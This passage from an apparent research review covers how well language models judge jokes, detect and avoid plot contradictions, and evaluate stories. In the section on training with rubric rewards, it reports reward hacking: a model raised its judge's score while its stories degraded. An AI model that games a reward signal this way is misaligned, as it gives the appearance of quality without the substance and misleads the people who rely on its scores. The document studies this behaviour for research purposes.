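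Some of the models' errors are hard to explain as taste. In the oogiri study, people gave winning answers taken from other prompts an average relevance score of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62, Gemini 3.20 and Claude 2.46. Relevance is much less a matter of preference than funniness. The models detected some of the mismatch, since they gave these answers lower relevance scores than any other human answers. But Gemini still rated them as funny as average human answers to the right prompt. Sakabe and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them less likely to give low scores, which would be a third explanation besides taste and poor comprehension. Position bias is also hard to explain as taste, because a card's place in a list has nothing to do with how funny it is.

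The caption experiments give better evidence for taste. GPT-4o gained about 15 points from examples of voters' choices, after better descriptions and explanations had each added about three. This suggests, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, that the model mainly lacked information about the audience, but they had no second audience to test this on. The fine-tuned model may have learned what *New Yorker* readers enjoy, or only surface features of popular captions, such as length or polish, that have little to do with the joke. The rule that beat every model at Cards Against Humanity shows how effective such shortcuts can be, since it draws on choices from thousands of rounds but involves no comprehension.

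Tikhonov and Ivanov tested their preference models across audiences. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted 83% of other Reddit choices, but only 52% of paid raters' choices and 51% of those on the researchers' own website. A model trained on the paid raters' choices predicted 72% of Reddit's choices and 66% of the website's. So the three groups share some preferences, but Reddit's voters also have many that are theirs alone or that come from how Reddit displays its jokes, which means no single ranking of jokes can be right for all three groups.

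In the same paper, when Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked an LLM which of two jokes was better, it agreed with people in 32 to 41% of cases, depending on the audience. Guessing would get 50%, so picking the joke the LLM rejected would have matched people's choices more often than following its advice, unless the researchers counted ties or unusable answers as errors. They don't explain the result. If the figures are right, the LLM can tell the two kinds of joke apart but tends to prefer the kind that people don't, which would be a difference in taste.

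Agreement between models doesn't settle the question, because human experts show a similar pattern, and it isn't a reason to think they fail to get the jokes. On the harder caption pairs in Zhou and colleagues' study, two of the experts agreed with each other 68% of the time but with the voters only 62% of the time. If each expert matched the voters at that rate, independently of the other, the two would agree about 53% of the time (.616² + .384²). Some pairs are probably easier than others, which would raise the experts' agreement, but people who have spent years editing and writing captions may also share a taste that the public doesn't.

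Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can score. On the harder pairs, the fine-tuned model's 63% is close to the highest score anyone has achieved, an expert's 68%. For Cards Against Humanity, the limit is unknown because only one person played each round. Suppose that in a typical round 25% of players would choose the most popular card and the rest would split evenly over the other nine. A perfect judge would always pick the most popular card and match a given player in 25% of rounds, while two players would match each other in only 12.5%. Under these assumptions, Claude, at nearly 18%, would predict a player's choice better than another player would. If players agreed with each other in 40% of rounds, the same score would be poor.

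## Can models keep a plot consistent and notice when it is not?

Anyone can check whether a plot contradicts itself, unlike whether a joke is funny. In early 2025, the best model detected contradictions in short stories about as well as English students did, but hardly any model did better than guessing on stories of a few thousand words. Models, including those from 2026, also contradict themselves in the stories they write. How often they do so is much less certain, because other models count the contradictions.

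### What counts as a continuity error

An early test of this kind was the story cloze test of 2016, in which a program reads a story of four sentences and picks the sensible ending from two. Stories that short leave little room for a plot to go wrong. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a harder test from longer stories, and began by defining what a model should look for. They treat a story *f* as a set *F* of propositions that are true in its world. A proposition φ in that set is a continuity error if

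isTrue(*f*, *F* \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬φ)

where *F* \ {φ} is everything in the set except φ, and ¬φ is its negation. In plain words, the rest of the story implies that the statement is false, as the sale of Mara's car implies that she can't still be driving it.

That inference relies on the unstated fact that people don't normally keep driving a car they have sold. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extended the definition to include readers' beliefs, using the philosopher David Lewis's account of truth in fiction. Roughly, a belief about the real world also holds in a story unless the story gives a reason to drop it. Conan Doyle never wrote that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories because nothing in them suggests that London is laid out differently. A fairy tale does give readers a reason to drop the belief that horses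 can't talk.

The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements is the mistake, since if Mara drives the car, that also implies she never sold it. Researchers usually treat the later one as the mistake. The definition is also too strict, because in formal logic a contradiction implies everything, so one slip would make every other statement in the story false. Readers tolerate some contradictions. Dr. Watson's war wound moves from his arm to his leg between two Holmes stories, and both are still easy to follow.

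Critics recognize other kinds of plot hole. Ahuja and colleagues count out-of-character behavior and impossible events as continuity errors because they contradict a trait or setting the story has established. Their definition excludes unresolved storylines, such as a prophecy that comes to nothing, and the stranger who turns up and pays Mara's surgeon, because neither contradicts anything the story has stated. Factual mistakes are a borderline case. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing at a lake that did not exist until five years after the ship sank, which is a contradiction only for viewers who know the lake's history.

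### How to plant a plot hole

To test detection, researchers need stories whose errors they already know about. Famous plot holes won't do, because models may have read discussions of them. Ahuja and colleagues planted new errors in old stories with a procedure that an invented example can illustrate:

- *Act one.* Tobias keeps a lighthouse and has been deaf since childhood. His lamp burns whale oil, and he lives with a dog.
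- *Act two.* One night a ship hits the rocks. The dog tugs at Tobias's blanket until he wakes.
- *Act three.* Tobias rows out and saves the crew, and the captain gives the dog a silver collar.

The procedure has six steps.

1. GPT-4o divides the story into acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes.
2. It scores each fact from 1 to 4 for its importance to the later acts, and the researchers keep those with a 2 or 3. The whale oil doesn't matter to the plot, and without the lighthouse there would be no plot. Tobias's deafness is in between.
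3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story with that fact negated. Tobias now has sharp hearing, and in act two the sailors' cries wake him.
4. The original first act is joined to the rewritten second and third acts. A man who has been deaf since childhood now wakes to distant cries.
5. A filter discards stories in which the later acts did not change or changed in more than five places. GPT-4o then reads the story with the altered lines marked, and has to find a continuity error in at least four of five attempts. If the rewritten dog merely jumped on the bed, the story should fail here, because that would wake a deaf man too.
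6. At least three people check the proposed error, and the majority decides.

GPT-4o had approved every story that people reviewed, with the suspicious lines pointed out to it, but people accepted only about 70% of them. GPT-4o therefore could not reliably do even this much easier version of the task.

The resulting benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 414 stories with an average length of 731 words. Half contain a planted error and half are untouched originals, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, 97 of which contain an error.

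### How well models detect the errors

Ahuja and colleagues scored models on two tasks. In detection, the model labels each story as containing a continuity error or not. In localization, a model that reports an error must also identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction, or it scores zero for that story. Nine English undergraduates did the same tasks on 50 of the short stories. The table gives scores in percent.

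| Reader | Detection, short | Localization, short | Detection, long | Localization, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 | 46 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 55 | 52 | 53 | 46 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 47 | 45 | 7 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
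| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 55 | 49 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| English undergraduates | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students' detection score but made different mistakes. It caught 83% of the planted errors, compared with their 64%. Based on the published precision figures, it also raised false alarms on about 31% of the untouched stories, compared with 12% for the students. People mostly overlooked details, while models more often misread the story, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or miscounting who was still alive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported an error in one story because a character vows not to try any suit more than once and then tries on several.

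Some of the plot holes that models reported in unaltered published stories were real. People checked 37 of Claude's reports and judged 8 to be correct. Ahuja and colleagues left the stories with real plot holes out of the final scores.

On the longer stories, guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, and few models scored above that range. Length makes the task harder because any two sentences might conflict, and a story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs while one of 200 sentences has 19,900. Checking the pairs one at a time doesn't work, because sentences often seem to conflict without the context that reconciles them. A small model that did this found an apparent contradiction in every story.

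Extra reasoning made little difference to most models. OpenAI's o1 scored 71% on the short stories at low effort and 69% at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the clearest exception, gaining seven points from extended thinking. For o3-mini, the main effect was that it reported errors more often. Judging from its precision and recall, it did so in about 14% of the long stories at low effort and nearly 90% at high effort, where its accuracy was slightly worse. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a mistaken suspicion and keep arguing for it.

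### Training a model to detect plot holes

Training has had a much larger effect than extra reasoning. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on FlawedFictions with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct yes-or-no answers. Its score rose from 57% to 89%. A variant that also penalized long answers reached 94% with six-token answers.

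These scores are well above the students' 76%, but there are reasons to doubt that they reflect better reading. Six tokens are barely enough to state an answer, let alone compare two parts of a plot. The method can do some reasoning without writing words, but ordinary reinforcement learning with the same penalty reached 92% with about 17 tokens. The model may instead have learned to recognize machine editing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote parts of every flawed story but no part of the originals, and its additions can stand out. In one Arthurian tale, the planted error mentions Sir Launcelot's "aloof demeanor and his singular pursuit of personal glory", which sounds more like a modern essay than a legend. The test set was also small, with about 62 stories, so a score of 94% means about four errors.

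Ahuja and colleagues had looked for this shortcut in models that weren't trained on the task. They made a version of the benchmark in which the stories without errors were also machine-written, using the complete rewrites from step 3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as before, so they weren't relying on signs of editing. A model trained on hundreds of examples has far more opportunity to learn such signs, and testing it on this version would help settle whether it relies on them.

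In another version, GPT-4o repaired the flawed stories by adding an explanation for the contradiction, such as Tobias having regained his hearing. Both models did much worse on these stories. They may have noticed the contradiction but missed its resolution, as a listener can notice that a punchline is odd without getting the joke. Nobody checked GPT-4o's repairs, so the repairs may instead have failed.

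### Contradictions in the stories that models write

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second copy checking its findings, on texts that models had written. The models summarized 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 short originals in a modern setting. The researchers reported over 50% more detected plot holes in the summaries than in the originals, and over 100% more in the retellings. The rates in the body of the paper put the smallest increases slightly below those figures. The detector flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which were the best. It flagged 14% of the short originals, compared with 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best writer, and 53% of those by GPT-4o mini, the worst.

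In one summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers who wake a dragon, so the dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases a prince. In some of the modern retellings, a horse talks to its owner and no character is surprised.

The detector's error rates on the short stories with planted plot holes allow a rough correction of these figures, like the one for HumorBench's grader. The detector caught 63% of the flawed stories and raised false alarms on about 14% of the sound ones, which puts the true rate for the retellings at about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 80% for GPT-4o mini. The correction assumes that models' own errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The error rates also suggest that comparing the summaries with the original fairy tales understates the increase in plot holes, because the originals were longer and the detector raises more false alarms on longer texts. The summaries'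 45% is a much larger increase over the 14% expected for a short text than over the originals' rate.

### ConStory-Bench

Stories under 1,200 words give a writer few facts to forget. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, which ask for a story from a bare premise, from an opening, from an outline, or from a given beginning and end. OpenAI's o4-mini then searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories:

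- timeline and plot, such as conflicting dates, a character in two places at once, effects without causes and abandoned plot elements
- characterization, such as forgotten experiences or abilities
- world-building, such as broken rules of magic or a city that moves
- factual detail, such as changes in appearance, names or numbers
- narrative style, such as unexplained shifts in perspective or tone

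The list is broader than the definition of a continuity error because it includes abandoned plot elements, which don't contradict anything. In a typical factual conflict, from a story about a box of books, the label dates the donation to 1983, but a character says it happened when she was in middle school, which was in the late 1970s.

The benchmark's main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. The table shows some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

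| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Factual detail | Timeline and plot | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 6,237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3,724 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 2,765 |
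| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so it made far fewer errors per word. Most models made more errors on prompts that gave only a premise than on other prompts, probably because they had to invent and then remember more of the facts themselves.

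Li and colleagues also recorded where each contradiction occurred. Models typically established a fact 15 to 30% of the way through the story and contradicted it around the middle. For conflicting dates, the average positions were 23% and 49%, or roughly 2,300 words apart in a 9,000-word story. For shifts in perspective, the conflicting passages were on average only 5% of the story apart, so these errors probably have less to do with memory.

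These positions are surprisingly early. If any two points in a story were equally likely to conflict, the later one would fall two-thirds of the way through on average. For the seven error types whose averages Li and colleagues list, it falls between 12% and 49% of the way through. Models might become more careful as a story goes on, but the checker might also miss more of the errors near the end.

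The researchers also found a possible warning sign of errors during writing. For two Qwen3 models, they measured entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each of the most likely next tokens. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain what to write next. In the smaller model, it averaged 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in passages with errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly", which goes too far because many of the errors involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. Comparing the entropy of wrong dates with that of correct ones would be a better test.

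### Counting errors with a judge that misses them

All of these counts rely on models to find the plot holes in models' stories, but models are unreliable at detecting plot holes. A low count can mean either that the model writing the story made few errors or that the model judging it missed them.

Li and colleagues had o4-mini check 200 stories in which another model had planted 1,000 errors. It found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), so the researchers concluded that automatic checking is more reliable than human judgment.

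The human result reflects working conditions more than ability. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. At eight hours a day, that leaves less than five minutes to read each story, find its five errors and copy out the conflicting quotations. Ahuja and colleagues allotted 15 minutes and paid five dollars per story, for stories of about 700 words with at most one error each. Their readers found 64% of the errors.

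The check on o4-mini doesn't transfer easily to real stories either. The model made 72 incorrect reports on the 200 test stories, or 0.36 per story, but only 0.09 reports of any kind per story on GPT-5's stories. Evidently, either o4-mini behaved differently on the two sets or some of the "incorrect" reports were real errors that nobody had planted. Either way, the 55% and 88% figures may not apply to GPT-5's stories. OpenAI developed both models, so they may also miss the same errors, which would unfairly favor GPT-5.

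The later paper *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used prompts from ConStory-Bench with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judge first read whole stories, and it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word stories. The number per 10,000 words fell by about half, so the writer seemed to improve with length, but Wan and Chen concluded that the count was low because the judge could not list everything in so long a text.

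They therefore placed a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and told the judge to report only contradictions that surface after it, using everything earlier as evidence. For stories of only 10,000 words, they compared leaving the marker out with putting it before the first chapter. Including the marker nearly tripled the number of reports. Wan and Chen checked the reports for 20 stories by hand and found that about the same proportion were genuine in both versions. Of all the genuine errors found in either version, the judge caught 38% without the marker and 91% with it. Without the marker, the instruction referred to something that wasn't there, but the judge reported fewer errors without any obvious sign of a problem.

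With the new judge and instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words when it wrote a story in one go, almost fifty times the 0.11 that the same formula gave GPT-5. It is implausible that OpenAI's models became that much less consistent. The rates are useful for comparing writers under one judge, but nearly useless for estimating how many errors a story contains. This also applies to *ConWriter* (2026), which uses o4-mini to check 20 stories in its evaluation of a system for keeping stories consistent.

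A second judge that sees only the reported errors can remove false alarms, but it can't add errors that the first judge missed. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for interactive stories, uses a second pass to re-examine each reported conflict and remove those without enough evidence. Such a check can also discard correct reports. When Ahuja and colleagues had a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the first one's findings, precision rose from 73% to 81%, but the share of planted errors still reported fell from 83% to 63%.

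### Stories by models of 2026

Wan and Chen compared two methods of writing long stories with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In both methods, the model outlines the story and writes one chapter at a time without the earlier chapters in its prompt. In the simpler method, it rewrites a summary of the story so far after every chapter. In the other, called NSTAgent, it keeps structured notes on the state of each character, past events and unfulfilled plot promises. It can also search, reread and correct earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every instance.

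| Writer and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Structured notes helped more as stories grew longer. A summary loses details each time the model rewrites it, and a detail that seemed minor in chapter 3 may matter in chapter 30. This suggests that many contradictions are failures of record-keeping. A model that understands that a deaf man can't wake to distant cries can still write a scene in which he does if its summary has dropped the word "deaf".

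### Mysteries without usable clues

Wagner and colleagues looked for mysteries that end in a deus ex machina, with a culprit no clue pointed to, by having two simulated readers guess the culprit after each paragraph. One is a gullible reader that follows the obvious clues, and the other is an expert that approximates the ideal reader in their model. The fair-play score is the expert's accuracy minus the gullible reader's. If the expert names the culprit correctly at 70% of the paragraphs and the gullible reader at 40%, the score is .30. A score near zero means the clues gave the expert no advantage.

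This method partly avoids the circularity because the story eventually reveals the culprit, so a program can check each guess. It still depends on the simulated expert's skill, because it treats a clue too subtle for the expert as missing.

Six of ten mysteries by Llama-3.3-70B and four of ten by GPT-4o gave the expert no meaningful advantage. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. Some famous stories fail a similar test with human readers in place of the expert, including three of the six Sherlock Holmes stories that Wagner and colleagues tested, though none of the five Hercule Poirot stories did. They attribute the Holmes failures to Conan Doyle being more interested in how a crime happened than in who committed it. People rated the published stories clearly more coherent than the models', but their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured coherence (.11 with simulated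 readers and .16 with human ones), so the score captures a small part of what readers mean by coherence.

### Do consistent writers also detect errors better?

The evidence is too thin for a firm answer, but keeping a plot consistent and noticing inconsistencies don't seem to be closely linked abilities. In Ahuja and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the retellings with the fewest detected errors but was barely better than chance at detecting errors itself. GPT-4o mini was poor at both. The model that checked the retellings came from the same family as Haiku, so self-preference may have led it to flag fewer of Haiku's errors. A model can also stay consistent more easily if it changes little of the story it retells.

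ConStory-Bench can't fill the gap, because its leading story-writing models are newer than the models in the FlawedFictions table. The best evidence on detection by a 2026 model is a side result of Wan and Chen's work. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge by planting explicit contradictions. It missed no more of them when up to 100,000 words came before. Explicit contradictions are easier to detect than those that depend on motives or common sense, but the result is still a large advance on early 2025 models, which struggled with stories of 2,700 words.

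Gurung and colleagues' training method suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could train a model only to detect plot holes, using a version of FlawedFictions without telltale signs of editing, and then test whether the model's own stories became more consistent. If they did, detecting plot holes and writing consistent stories would share an underlying skill.

Wan and Chen told the models writing their stories to fix inconsistencies where necessary, with up to three corrections per chapter, so the models could use both abilities at once. In stories of 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made an average of 2.3 corrections and GPT-5.6 Luna made 0.1, while the judge reported about seven contradictions in the last 10,000 words alone. Even if half of those reports were false alarms, the models left nearly all of their errors in place. They may not have looked for them. West and colleagues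 had to question GPT-4 about its own stories to expose its mistakes, and Wan and Chen's models rarely questioned themselves in this way. Luna reread only about 28 chapters per story and hardly ever searched for a detail.

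## Can models judge the quality of stories, including their own?

In 2023, models did badly at writing short fiction and at judging it. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writing experts what makes a story creative and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. The researchers modeled it on an established psychological test that looks for many, varied, unusual and detailed ideas. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories of about 1,400 words each, 12 by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

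The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. ChatGPT's stories passed 9%, and Claude's, the best of any model's, passed 30%. Three experts assessed each story. A story's total is more reliable than the verdict on any one test, because the experts agreed only moderately on single tests (Fleiss' kappa was .41, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement) but more closely on how many tests a story passed (the correlation was .69).

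When the researchers had the three models, all from 2023, apply the same tests, the models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. The models didn't even reliably separate the professional stories from the others. The two groups differed so much that a judge who passed every professional story and failed every other one would have had a correlation of about .6 with the experts.

### Stories that people rate alike and a model does not

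Since then the gap between human and model stories has closed for ordinary readers, at least when the human writers are amateurs. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from each other's prompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 stories from other prompts in the same collection. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B rated them on the same scales, one quality at a time. The table shows the average ratings for six of the eleven qualities.

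| Quality | People, human stories | People, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People's ratings of the two groups of stories differed significantly only for authenticity and elaboration, and the models' stories scored higher on both. With eleven qualities tested, the difference in authenticity could well be due to chance. Llama rated the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every one of these stories full marks for creativity and five other qualities.

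The result doesn't mean that models now write as well as the professionals in the 2023 study, because the human stories were a random sample from a forum and most of the raters weren't literary experts. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read a human plot in a model's wording. This may have made the human and model stories seem more alike than they were.

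Llama's bias is also uneven. It rated the model stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories on novelty, while people rated them 0.15 points higher. On creativity the gaps were almost the same, 0.10 for Llama and 0.11 for people, but Llama gave the human stories 4.90 out of 5, so its gap could not have been larger.

### A judge's own text and a familiar style

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favor text written by itself or by similar models more than human raters would. The judge may favor its own text in particular or a style that many models share. Tutone and colleagues describe Llama's bias as self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the 200 stories, so its scores can only be evidence that it favors a familiar style.

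To separate the two, researchers need judges that have also written some of the stories. Suppose people give stories by human writers, model A and model B an average of 3.0 each. Model A gives the human stories 3.8, model B's stories 4.4 and its own 4.5. Compared with people's scores, model A adds 0.8 points to every story, another 0.6 for the style of models and only 0.1 more for its own work.

All three judges in the oogiri study had also written answers. They overrated models' answers in general, but Claude ranked its own answers last. A shared preference for models' style explains this pattern better than a preference for their own text.

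There is some evidence about what makes a style appealing to a model. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the story and *p*ᵢ is the probability a language model gave to the *i*-th of them. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Llama's scores for all eleven qualities were lower for stories with higher perplexity, and the relation was strongest for novelty and originality. Llama thus gave higher marks for being new to the stories that a model found easier to predict. Bias may not be the whole explanation, because people also gave slightly lower scores to the less predictable stories, some of which may simply have been clumsy.

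Llama was also a poor judge of the human stories alone. Its rank correlation with people's ratings (Kendall's τ) was .31 for elaboration, .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. That noise would lower any judge's correlations, but it doesn't easily explain why the correlation was so much lower for surprise than for elaboration. People's creativity scores were most closely associated with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's were most closely associated with elaboration. Unlike the amount of detail in a story, surprise can't be judged from the text alone, because it depends on what a reader expected.

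### Choosing among their own stories

A bias toward models' style does little harm when the same model wrote every candidate, because each draft gets roughly the same bonus. This may be one reason Motwani and colleagues got encouraging results from much smaller models. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, choose among their own stories by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single drafts more than half the time, even when the model had only two drafts to choose from. The win rate rose steadily with the number of drafts, and was higher for the larger model at every number.

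Comparing stories in pairs avoids the problem with Llama's scores because the judge has to pick the better story and can't give every story the same 5.00. Some picks may be wrong, but the errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

For two drafts, Motwani and colleagues show that the generator–verifier gap, the gain from choosing, is a product:

gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one, minus one half, averaged with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, the gain is 10 × 0.1, or one point. The larger Qwen model's advantage could therefore come from better judgment or from drafts that vary more in quality, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone.

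The bigger uncertainty is whether GPT-5.2 is a good standard of quality, because people did not check the stories the models picked. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both rate ornate prose higher than readers do, Qwen could find a more ornate story when it has more drafts to choose from. The measured gain would then grow with the number of drafts even if readers liked the picks less. It would also grow with model size if the larger model's preferences were closer to GPT-5.2's.

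### Training on those choices

People did judge the stories in the next part of the work, where Motwani and colleagues trained a model using its own comparisons of its stories. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, addresses a problem with a simpler method, in which a judge scores each story from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric of criteria such as a coherent plot and natural dialogue. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the simpler method, its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, stalled at 55 to 65%.

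This is reward hacking, because the model raised the judge's score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Its stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray symbols and foreign words. One story has a string of punctuation marks in place of the number of years a reporter has covered small-town oddities.

In one experiment, researchers trained separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Scores on that criterion kept rising through 200 steps of training, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. At first, a model that improves its plots also writes better stories. Later, it gains more by exploiting what the judge rewards as good plotting, and the rest of the story gets worse. Capping the score at 1 adds to the problem, because once every draft scores close to 1, the scores no longer distinguish good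 drafts from bad ones.

A single score for many criteria also contains little information about any one of them. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when two stories are closely matched, a verdict that weights *K* criteria equally carries about 1/*K*² as much information about one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With their 13 criteria, that is about 1/169.

Rubric Curriculum RL changes both the kind of score and the target:

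1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares each of the 28 pairs on one criterion at a time.
3. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so five wins earn 5/7, or .71.
4. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a new criterion. The newest counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half.

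The average reward in each group of eight is always one half, so the rewards can't all drift toward the maximum. The new criteria keep the model from exploiting any single criterion for too long.

The researchers also worked out when such training should help. For a small update of strength β, the expected improvement in quality is approximately

(β/2) × gap

The improvement stops if the drafts become too similar (μ falls to 0) or if the judge can no longer tell them apart (ν falls to 0). If the model learns to write stories that exploit the judge's mistakes, ν becomes negative and further training makes the stories worse.

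Three professionals with creative writing experience compared 500 pairs of stories by the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version's story 70.5% of the time. Their preference for it was weakest on coherence, at 61.5%. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. The untrained model's own comparisons were the only reward in training, so they must have tracked something that readers value.

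However, the researchers wrote the 13 criteria, so the experiment shows that a small model can apply a list of literary virtues but doesn't show that it could have written one. The untrained Qwen3-4B is also a weak opponent. Against the untrained Qwen3-14B, training raised the model's win rate from 1.8% to 27.9%, as judged by GPT-5.2. This is a large gain, but the trained model still clearly lost.

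People also did not compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence that it is better comes only from LLM judges. On the researchers' main benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave the fully trained model a win rate of 73.9% against the untrained one, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on fixed scores. Training with pairwise comparisons but without introducing criteria gradually reached 69.6%, while introducing criteria gradually but using ordinary scores reached only 55.7%. The pairwise comparisons therefore account for most of the improvement, and the four points added by introducing criteria gradually could easily be chance, because each evaluation covered only 40 pairs of stories.

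The choice of judge affects the size of the gain. On a second benchmark, the trained model won 69.3% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge but 59.2% when Claude Opus 4.5 was. When Claude instead scored the stories one at a time, it rated the trained model's stories slightly lower than the untrained model's (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

### Judges trained on readers' choices

Another approach is to train a judge on readers' choices. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as the better. They used 43,827 pairs for training and another 2,480, all posted from 2023 onward, for testing.

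Votes also depend on exposure, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later and had less time to collect votes. They then balanced the lengths of winners and losers, because the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs. A small judge trained on more than a million pairs without this balancing usually just picked the longer story. It was right 70% of the time, less often than the judges trained on the balanced set.

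Their trained judges are reward models, which are models that score texts so that the scores can guide training or selection. The most accurate type gives each story a score *r* and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When two stories have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one readers prefer, and a story that leads by 1.27 has a 78% chance. Training adjusts the model so that the stories readers preferred get higher scores. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the Reddit vote.

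| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained judge that explains before choosing | 72% |
| Trained judge that only scores (Llama 8B) | 78% |

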